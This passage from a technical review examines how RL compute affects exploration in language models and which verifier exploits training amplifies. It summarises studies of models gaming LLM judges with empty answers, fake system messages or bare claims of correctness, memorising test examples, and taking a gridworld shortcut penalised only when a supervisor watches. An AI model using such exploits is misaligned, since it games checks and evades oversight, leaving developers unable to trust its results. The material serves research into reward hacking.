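The filter in ExpDis checks a response's answer, its length and the absence of loops, but not its reasoning. If a similar procedure trained a coding model, a program that printed the expected outputs would pass, and the preference for short responses would favour it. Suppose this exploit appears in 1% of rollouts and is always shorter than an honest solution. With 16 rollouts per problem, it appears on about 15% of problems, and the filter picks it every time. If all the problems also have honest solutions, the exploit's share rises from 1% of rollouts to 15% of the fine-tuning set.

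The student would then imitate the exploit without having to discover it, and its own reinforcement learning would reward the exploit again. The next explorers start from that student. ExpDis also resets its novelty measure for every explorer and round, so a familiar exploit would look as new as anything else. Using a separate explorer protects the student only from damage that the filter can detect, which does not include exploits that fool the verifier.

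Storing solutions carries a related risk, because a program that exploits the scoring gets a high score and later attempts are then more likely to start from it. The organisers of the graphics-processor contest found that the winning program in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment stored intermediate values at reduced precision. The rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads.

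Merging specialists can remove the verifier from the last stage. *Motif 3* (2026) switched off grading of the student's work during distillation, so the student learned only from its seven teachers' token probabilities. If a specialist had learned an exploit, it would pass it on wherever the student's responses made the exploit possible, and no reward check would catch it. Developers using such a pipeline have to stop exploits while the specialists are training. NVIDIA did some of this for its software teacher by deleting later versions of the code from each task and blocking downloads, so that the model could not copy the official fix.

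## What more training compute adds

The techniques described so far change how a model explores. A developer can also keep the same technique and use more compute, by training for more steps, sampling more rollouts per prompt, or adding harder problems and ordering them better. These changes can give rare behaviours more chances to appear, but the model may still fail to learn them.

### How rare a behaviour a run can reach

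If a behaviour has the same probability p in every rollout, the pass@k formula also gives the chance that it appears at least once in N rollouts:

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

If a rare behaviour has probability p of appearing in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in N rollouts depends almost entirely on the product pN. Ten times as many rollouts therefore give the same chance of seeing a behaviour that is ten times rarer. The chance passes 95% when N is about 3/p, which is about 3 million rollouts for a one-in-a-million behaviour.

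The number of training steps is a poor measure of N. Zhai and colleagues trained their search agent for 1,000 steps but used only 16,000 rollouts (ten passes over 200 problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each pass). *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2025) used about 20 million rollouts in 191 steps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) used about 1.6 million in 200 steps.

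| Training run | Steps | Rollouts | Rarest behaviour with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 1,000 | 16,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 200 | 1.6 million | 1 in 550,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 5.3 million | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 191 | 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The last column applies to a behaviour that could occur on any prompt. The solution to a particular problem can appear only in that problem's rollouts, and R1-Zero's training used about 26 per question. With that many rollouts, the chance of sampling the solution at least once reaches 95% only if the model finds it in about 1 of every 9 attempts.

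### When the relation is wrong

The relation assumes that p stays fixed, but training changes p. Suppose a behaviour has three steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, so the whole behaviour has a probability of one in a million. If the verifier rewards only the complete behaviour, the first success takes a million rollouts on average. If it rewards each step, and the model masters each one before moving on to the next, the first success at each step takes about 100 rollouts, or 300 in total.

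A single success does not make a step reliable, so 300 rollouts is too low. Suppose each success raises a step's probability by a fifth, which is roughly what GRPO's usual clipping limit allows in one update. The model then needs 100 rollouts for the first success, 83 for the second, 69 for the third and so on. The total is about 600 rollouts per step, or 1,800 for all three steps. Under the same rule, learning the whole behaviour from complete successes would take about 6 million.

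This saving requires a reward for the early steps. A verifier might give partial credit, or the training set might include easier problems that need only the first step. Without either, getting only the first step right earns no reward, and the relation holds unchanged.

Training can also make a behaviour rarer. Entropy collapse narrows the range of outputs the model samples, and most of it happens early in a run. If a behaviour's probability halves every 100 steps, it can be expected to appear no more times in an unlimited run than in 200 steps at its starting probability. Extra steps late in a run may therefore add many rollouts but little exploration.

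### More steps

ProRL, which NVIDIA published in 2025, is the best-known test of long training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, ProRL periodically resets the reference model so the KL penalty does not keep the policy close to its starting point.

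The ProRL paper claimed that long training uncovers solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Wu and colleagues re-evaluated the model and found more problems lost than gained. The boxnet puzzle was the best evidence of expansion. Between the first version of ProRL and the second, which was trained for longer, the numbers of problems gained and lost each rose by 12, so the extra training did not narrow the gap.

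Average scores also stopped improving. Liu and colleagues trained the second version beyond 3,000 steps with the same recipe. After another 225 steps, its score on logic puzzles had risen from 61.3 to 62.1, but after 535 it had fallen to 61.5. The mathematics score changed by less than half a point.

Cheng and colleagues ran an independent test on larger models, training Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampling up to 1,024 responses per test problem. On mathematics, the most common result was higher single-try accuracy but lower pass@1024 than the base model, as Yue and colleagues had found with fewer samples. On boxnet, however, Qwen's single-try accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, but its single-try accuracy fell.

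The boxnet result supports part of ProRL's claim, since gains at large k again appeared where the base model rarely succeeded. These two models had trained only on mathematics, so practice with boxnet's answer format can't explain the gain, though the training may have made them better at following instructions. The choice of training problems also mattered, since adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training set reversed the direction of the change in its pass@1024 on CodeContests, a set of programming problems.

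Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that a model solves about once in 1,000 tries. Raising a problem's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 lifts its pass@1024 from 10% to 64%, while raising it from 10% to 40% has almost no effect. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability between existing strategies can raise or lower the benchmark score. For example, training might favour a rare strategy required for boxnet and suppress one required for a few hard AIME problems. Their proof assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it shows that pass@k can rise without new strategies, but not whether training ever creates them.

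They also looked for new strategies directly, using a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by approach, with 16 responses per question from each of the base and trained models. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one coding question, 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search, while all 16 base responses compared pairs directly.

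Sixteen base responses are too few to show that these approaches are new. An approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time. A second set of 16 base responses would also contain some approaches missing from the first, so the 12.7% figure can't count as evidence of expansion until it is compared with the same figure for a second base set.

### More rollouts per prompt

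BroRL starts from the ProRL model that had stopped improving, and raises the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512. Liu and colleagues justify this by analysing how one update changes the total probability of correct tokens. Rewarding the correct tokens in the sample and penalising the incorrect ones can only raise that total. Tokens outside the sample also change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, and this can lower the total. For a token of probability p, the expected size of the unsampled term is

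$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

which shrinks as N grows. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, large samples eliminated cases in which a correct token lost probability. About 8% of the simulated tokens were correct, so the simulation says little about problems where success is one in a million.

The experiment on the real model gave small gains. Both versions ran on the same 64 GPUs.

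| Continued training | Hours | Samples | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | 134 | 10.4 million | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts per prompt | 123 | 14.1 million | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts per prompt | 174 | 20.0 million | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Part of the advantage is efficiency. Generating 512 responses per prompt used the chips more fully, which nearly doubled the number of samples per second. The larger groups also contained both successes and failures more often, so 62% of their samples were usable, compared with 41% for groups of 16.

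In a paired test on more than 10,000 problems, BroRL's accuracy on one try was a third of a percentage point higher than ProRL's after about 140 hours. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. The comparisons mostly measure accuracy on a single try, so they don't show that BroRL solves problems its starting model could not. Neither method improved consistently on some of the harder benchmarks, and the paper suggests that 512 rollouts may have been too few.

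The result may not even come from the number of rollouts per prompt. The BroRL run used 128 prompts per step instead of 512, but eight times as many rollouts in total, and its learning rate was nearly three times as high. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 while holding the total batch fixed, and found almost no change in their training curves. Larger total batches, however, raised the level that performance was approaching. The group-size finding agrees with the rarity relation, because splitting the same number of rollouts among fewer prompts does not raise the expected number of successes if the prompts are equally hard. Groups of several hundred might still behave differently, since neither study tested them at a fixed batch size.

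### Better-ordered problems

A curriculum chooses problems near the limit of what the model can do and changes them as the model improves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested one on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each of three rounds works as follows:

1. Sample up to 256 responses to every training problem and sort the problems by how many tries the first success takes.
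2. Fine-tune the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems that took more than 32 tries or remained unsolved.
3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulty that still includes problems the model sometimes solves.

With the curriculum, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models across the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and MATH500, compared with 0.5 points below them with ordinary GRPO. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen3-8B went from 23.3% to 50.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 20.0% on the 2025 AIME, and ordinary GRPO beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

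Cai and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning moving beyond the base model, but the teacher supplies solutions that the base model may almost never produce. Their main comparison does not include the ordering without the teacher, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from each. The teacher is essential in the paper's own account of the method, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every rollout fails.

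Some of the figures also conflict. The summary lists 86 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not solve before training, but the model's pass@256 scores imply about 53. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the main results give the curriculum model's accuracy on one try as 63.9%, but the detailed results give 46.1% for one try and 63.9% for two. Several base scores also look suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model distilled for long reasoning solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME in 256 tries, less than any of the other four models. A tight limit on response length could explain this, and training that shortened answers would then look like new ability. The gains at large k may be real, but these results are weak evidence of their size.

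### Problems the base model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of expansion. It introduces DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems grouped into families. One family is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text syntax for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. In the family they studied most closely, a program has to accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours.

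A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 tries each. That makes 12,800 failures, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,300. After training, the same model solved all 100 problems.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward stalled. Rewarding the share of test cases a program passed helped the model learn at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. After this warm-up, the researchers switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

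Gradual learning could explain the jump without any sudden insight. Each step used 768 rollouts by default, so even a 0.1% success rate would give about three successes every four steps. A success rate that grows by a constant factor from such a low level looks flat for a long time on a chart with a linear scale.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can bring a behaviour into effective support without worked solutions from a teacher. It also fits with learning in steps, since training with partial credit got the model to the point where it sometimes produced complete solutions. But compute alone was not enough, because the pass-or-fail run stalled without the warm-up. The main result also covers one narrow family of problems, and a single method may solve nearly all of them. Sun and colleagues report that trained models transferred what they learned to harder variants and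 some new combinations of skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

### Combining known skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims that learning to combine skills would let a model reach complex behaviours without finding each one by chance. According to the summary in *Select and Improve* (2026), the paper found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has.

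*Select and Improve* found a narrower effect, in which reinforcement learning extended a model's existing ability to combine steps but did not create that ability. Its problems chain several algebra questions, each using the previous answer. A model that had seen worked examples with two parts improved substantially when trained by reinforcement learning on problems with three to five. A model that knew the separate skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve.

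*OMEGA* (2025) is less encouraging. It trained models on problems that each needed one of two mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but the models almost always failed to combine them. The exceptions involved closely related skills. *OMEGA* left combined problems out of training, while *Select and Improve* trained on them and still saw no gain without earlier examples. Training on separate skills therefore doesn't reliably make the combined behaviour likely enough to earn its first reward.

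### Scaling curves and plateaus

Scaling studies ask how performance changes with compute when the recipe stays fixed. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare recipes, and fitted a curve that levels off:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The paper's own recipe, ScaleRL, has a B of about 2, so it reaches about 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times C_mid, and 99% at ten times.

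They tested the curve on an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. The second half of the run closely followed the forecast they had made from the first 50,000 GPU-hours. The estimated ceiling for ScaleRL was a pass rate of 0.61 on held-out mathematics problems, with an error of about 0.02 between repeated runs.

The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model, so it is not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and longer responses also raised it but slowed early progress. Once the good choices were in place, most remaining changes affected only how fast the model approached the ceiling. Dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time, a simple kind of curriculum, helped in early tests but mattered little in the full recipe. The starting model mattered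 much more. One with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

These curves track average accuracy, which is a poor measure of whether the trained model can do things the base model can't. A pass rate of 0.61 could mean that the model always solves 61% of problems and never solves the rest, or that it solves every problem 61% of the time. Average accuracy could also level off while the model is still gaining and losing rare solutions.

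Later studies disagree about whether scores are nearing a plateau. Cheng and colleagues report that in Meta's account of its Muse Spark model (April 2026), training scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of steps adds the same amount. They also cite a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues of how model size, data and compute interact in training on mathematics, and one by Shen and colleagues that links the gains from reinforcement learning to pre-training.

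Cheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of curve by fitting both to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line must eventually flatten, and a good fit over a twofold range of compute can't show where.

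### Small models and frontier runs

The evidence on expansion comes mainly from small models. ProRL and BroRL used models with 1.5 billion parameters, DELTA's main experiment used 4 billion, the curriculum study used 7 or 8 billion, and the Berkeley study used 12 and 14 billion. A larger model may already solve the problems that a small one learns to solve through training, but it may also have more skills that training could combine, so it is unclear whether larger models would show more or less expansion.

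Public information about the largest runs is mostly about compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. These figures don't show how many rollouts each developer sampled, how long the responses were, or which problems the starting models could already solve in thousands of tries.

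At R1-Zero's ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pre-training compute, a 27-fold increase in the former would make the two equal. If the rollouts stayed the same length and the probabilities did not change, the extra compute would reach behaviours 27 times rarer. A three-step behaviour with a 1% chance at each step would gain far more from a verifier that rewarded the first step than from this increase.

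## Which exploits reinforcement learning finds

Training strengthens an exploit only if the policy samples it and the verifier accepts it. The chance of sampling an exploit depends on how rare it is and how many rollouts are run, but even one that appears in every batch gets no reward if the verifier always rejects it. A verifier may also have a serious flaw that no rollout exploits.

### Exposure

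Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number. An exploit's propensity p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show it, and its acceptance rate a is how often the verifier wrongly passes it. With N rollouts per training step, its exposure is

$$x = N\,p\,a$$

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that makes up 1.4% of responses and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 3.2.

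The verifier in this study is a language model that judges whether an answer matches a reference. Developers use such judges when a simple rule can't compare the answers. Some judges accept a lone punctuation mark, an empty opening phrase or a bare claim to be correct. An audit can reveal these flaws, but it can't show which ones a policy will find.

### Tests with seeded exploits

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 families of exploit, all responses with no real mathematical work. Before this training, the model produced only 19 such responses out of 174,760.

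They therefore seeded the exploits before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers. They replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of these answers with examples from each family, and rotated the percentages between three starting models so that a family's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it. In total, exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data.

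The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each. Four judges accounted for 24 runs, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Three other judges accounted for nine runs, and the remaining three were controls with no seeding. An exploit counted as taking off if two tests in a row showed a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of test responses that used the exploit and passed despite being wrong.

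Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take off had the highest exposure, which is the product of acceptance rate and propensity. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither, so it could be identified only by its exposure.

Those 12 runs came from only three starting models, so they are less independent than they look. Six later runs each had their own starting model, seeded with only two exploits that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one exploit and a single factor pointed to the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows two of the six runs.

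| Run | Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of expertise | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Took off at step 60 |
| A | Explanation with no working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Did not take off |
| B | Explanation with no working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Took off at step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Did not take off |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. Its advantage over the acceptance rate alone is smaller for predicting whether an exploit will take off at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploit that took off above one that did not 97.4% of the time. The acceptance rate alone did so 93.7% of the time, so auditing the judge already provides most of the information needed for this prediction.

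However, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether training would lead to exploitation. One judge with 97.9% accuracy led to exploitation in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was built from (93.3%) did so in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the exploits far more often. Another judge, with only half a billion parameters, accepted each exploit on at most 0.4% of problems, and none of its runs led to exploitation.

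### When exploitation starts

The step at which the first exploit took off was roughly proportional to one over its exposure. The fitted relation is

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

This relation predicts exploitation at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 54 for an exposure of 5. It would hold if an exploit had to be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before it became frequent. In the main runs, that number was between 234 and 804. The relation is approximate, and the six later runs reached exploitation at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step.

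No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, and the three unseeded runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Even if a judge accepted every exploit in all 14 families, the untouched model would earn fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from them. At that rate, 300 rewards would take about 10,000 steps, and the fitted relation gives almost the same figure. This estimate extrapolates to more than 30 times the length of any run in the study.

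The true figure could be higher, because 0.03 is the total for all 14 families and assumes a judge that never rejects them. With only one reward every 33 steps, other updates might erase the effect of each success before the next one arrived. Lyu and colleagues saw seeded exploits fade unless the judge accepted them. But a policy might find an exploit outside the 14 families, or other training might make one of those families more common.

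Training for 10,000 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces about 2.6 million rollouts, roughly half as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. A 300-step run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that large training runs will also be free of it, even if the propensity to exploit is equally low in both.

### Blocking one exploit

Blocking one exploit may just lead the model to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one exploit. In two, they blocked the exploit that had originally taken off first, and a different one took off only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the exploit that had originally taken off first did so again. Exposure predicted which exploit would take off first in three of the four runs, while the acceptance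 rate alone predicted it in none.

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict which exploit will dominate. In three of the six two-exploit runs, the other seeded exploit had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5. Across the whole study, six runs had a second exploit, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

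This is because GRPO compares responses within groups. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of responses at the start. An exploit that it accepts 61% of the time scores well above average, so training makes it more common. Once that exploit fills most groups, the average is close to 61%, and only a response with a higher acceptance rate can displace it. Propensity therefore matters most early in training, and the judge's worst flaw matters more later. The policy must still sample the exploit with the higher acceptance rate, though. In run A, that exploit was the explanation with no working, but it disappeared from the policy's responses and never took over.

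### Harder problems

All the exploitation in the study happened on hard problems. On easy problems, exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become common. The vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of early responses to easy problems, so an exploit with a similar acceptance rate did no better than an honest attempt. On hard problems they accepted only 19% to 23%, and each accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

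Tests of finished models show a similar pattern. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts available, such as cleaning data and searching logs. Every model took the shortcuts more often when the honest work became harder and the shortcuts stayed the same. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for any one model that started near zero could be chance, but the overall pattern is clear.

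*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and also found that most models used them more as the games got harder. In one experiment, three models played a word game ten times in a row with a memory of the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but then used it almost every time. The models weren't trained between games, so the repetition came from their context and not from changes to their weights.

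### Comparing training recipes

A model with a high initial exploit rate will not necessarily fall into reward hacking sooner than a model trained differently. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems. The runs used 33 recipes, which differed in model size, problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts per prompt. Each environment had one of two deliberate flaws. Either the model could supply its own weak test, or the verifier accepted any program that passed the examples shown in the prompt.

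Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. A model with a higher initial exploit rate sometimes reached onset much later than one with a lower rate. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times under different training recipes, and the timing varied even between repeated runs of one recipe.

These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who ranked exploits within a single run. Exploits in the same run share a learning rate, problems and number of rollouts, so differences in those factors largely cancel out in the ranking, but not when comparing recipes. In Lyu and colleagues' own data, for example, an exposure of 9.4 had no effect on easy problems, while 1.92 was enough on hard ones.

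The two studies also measure different points in an exploit's growth. One measures when exploitation starts, defined as a rise of five percentage points, and the other measures when it becomes dominant, defined as a share of one half, so an exploit might start early but spread slowly. Deng and colleagues' initial rate includes attempted exploits that earn no reward, so it is closer to a measure of propensity than of exposure.

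More rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues give the natural explanation that a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce. But the number of prompts per step appears to have stayed at 16, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt also raised the total from 256 to 1,024 per step. If the number of steps to onset is inversely proportional to exposure, this fourfold increase in exposure would bring onset in a quarter of the steps but after the same number of rollouts. Onset in fewer steps therefore does not show that using more rollouts per prompt finds more exploits for the same amount of sampling.

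Exploits also began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other problem orders. This may be because the hard problems were left until late in training, when honest successes were rare and there was little besides exploits to reinforce. The result fits the contrast between hard and easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to choose better problem orders. It tracks the chances of a correct solution, an exploit or anything else on each problem, and learns from earlier runs how an outcome on one problem changes those chances on others. The four orders they selected using it delayed the onset of exploits by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders. Accuracy before onset was also slightly higher, so the delay did not come from slower learning.

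After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the typical onset for eight recipes on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each recipe as the forecast gave an average error of 23.5%. One recipe had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the simulator still does much better, at least for problems from the set it learned from.

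Exposure explains one result poorly. When the verifier checked only the visible examples, faulty programs that happened to pass were fairly common and programs that memorised the examples were much rarer, yet memorisation came to dominate. This is probably because a faulty program for one problem does not help with the next, while memorisation works on all of them. An exposure score can therefore mislead if it counts many unrelated mistakes as one behaviour.

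### What a model knows before training

Very little seeding may be needed. According to Lyu and colleagues, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa et al., 2026) found that a behaviour resurfaces in reinforcement learning if about 1% of the fine-tuning data shows it. In a set of 2,000 examples, that would be 20, which a developer could include by accident when distilling from a model that already exploits its verifier.

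Lyu and colleagues' own runs suggest that larger doses are riskier. With the four main judges, there were 112 pairs of an exploit and a run at each dose. Exploitation developed in none of these pairs at a dose of 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. The trend just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because one exploit tends to crowd out the rest.

A model can also learn about an exploit without seeing examples of its use. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic either described the exploits in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on invented articles and papers about them. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), using open models and programming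 problems with three known flaws.

| Source of knowledge | Olmo (7 and 32 billion parameters) | GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Learned to exploit | Learned to exploit |
| Invented documents | Learned to exploit | Did not learn to exploit |
| Both | Learned to exploit | Learned to exploit |

The models learned to use the exploits at most of the KL penalty weights tested, even though the prompt prohibited them. The models had learned what the exploits were from the documents, but this mostly did not make them use the exploits more often before reinforcement learning. The GPT-OSS models may have known about the exploits but tried them too rarely to earn a first reward.

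The difference between the model families has other possible causes. Golechha and colleagues added the documents to the Olmo models before any post-training, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training. That training may have made the GPT-OSS models less willing to use exploits they knew about.

Exploits can be slow to appear on their own, so some researchers don't wait for them. Lyu and colleagues cite work by the research group EleutherAI (2026) that used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning to anticipate reward hacking. Fine-tuning can show how a model behaves once it has learned an exploit, but not whether reinforcement learning would have found the exploit.

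### Exploits that nobody taught

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to work out a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", from labelled examples. A weak verifier checked only whether the answer gave each example the right label, so a model could pass by listing the labels. A stricter verifier renamed the objects first, so that a list would fail but a general rule would still pass.

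They then trained two copies of the same base model, changing only the verifier. With the weak verifier, a gap between the weak and strict scores opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the strict verifier it stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the flaw in the weak verifier caused the exploit, although it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

The result does not contradict Lyu and colleagues' unseeded runs. Listing the labels is an obvious response when a model can't find a rule, and the weak verifier accepts every correct list. A single punctuation mark is a much stranger answer to a mathematics problem. The probabilities of a model producing these two exploits could easily differ by a factor of thousands, though neither study measured both.

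Deng and colleagues' models also found exploits without seeding or a description of them. In one environment, however, the models were prompted to write the simplest code that would pass the examples shown, which comes close to inviting the exploit.

Meta found an agent exploiting its language-model judge during training in the environment behind Gaia2, Meta's benchmark for assistants that operate simulated apps. *ARE* (2025) describes how the agent learned to fill its output with convoluted code, which led the judge to accept answers it should have rejected. The exploit developed gradually as the output grew more complicated, so an audit of the starting policy might have missed it.

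### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

If reinforcement learning finds exploits and makes them common, models trained mainly with it should use exploits more often. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning, used exploits in 0.6% of attempts (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero, trained mainly with reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

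The cause of the gap is less certain, because the two models differ in all of their post-training and Thaman did not test the base model they share. If that model also used exploits in about 14% of attempts, the gap would be due to V3's fine-tuning suppressing them rather than reinforcement learning increasing them. Thaman reports that within each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's sets of models, those with more reasoning-focused reinforcement learning also used more exploits, but those models differ in even more ways.

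Some of the detailed figures are also hard to explain. Thaman's stated sample comes to roughly 70 scored attempts per model in each of the four kinds of task. A single exploit in 70 attempts would be a rate of 1.4%, yet the paper reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3. This discrepancy is too small to explain the overall gap, but the breakdown by task deserves little weight.

### When more exploration would remove an exploit

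Exploration can also lead a policy away from an exploit, if an honest strategy would earn more and the policy has not yet found it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using gridworlds, which are small maps that a language model reads as text and navigates. Each gridworld has an observed reward, which training maximises, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

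In one gridworld, the model is supposed to complete laps of a track. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters instead learned to step back and forth over one rewarding square. For the two largest, the observed reward, which was used in training, levelled off at about 22, and the hidden reward ended near zero. Completing laps would have earned an observed reward of about 50, so the exploit was a poor strategy even for maximising the training reward. The models settled on the exploit early and never sampled the better strategy.

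Entropy regularisation did not help. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models settled on the same strategies, and with 0.1 they produced incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models needed to commit to a different route for many moves, and that random variation in individual tokens does not produce this. Neither giving credit to individual steps nor training larger models reliably fixed the problem.

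They tested a prompt that encouraged exploration in another gridworld, where a short route crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The prompt delayed the exploit, but the models still converged on it. Better exploration might not have helped, because a policy that had tried both routes would still earn more from the short one when the supervisor is absent.

Çağatan and Zhao compared only four rollouts at a time. A strategy that appears once in 1,000 rollouts would appear in about 0.4% of such groups. Their results are evidence against entropy bonuses and exploration prompts, but they provide little evidence about much larger groups.

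### When more exploration would find more exploits

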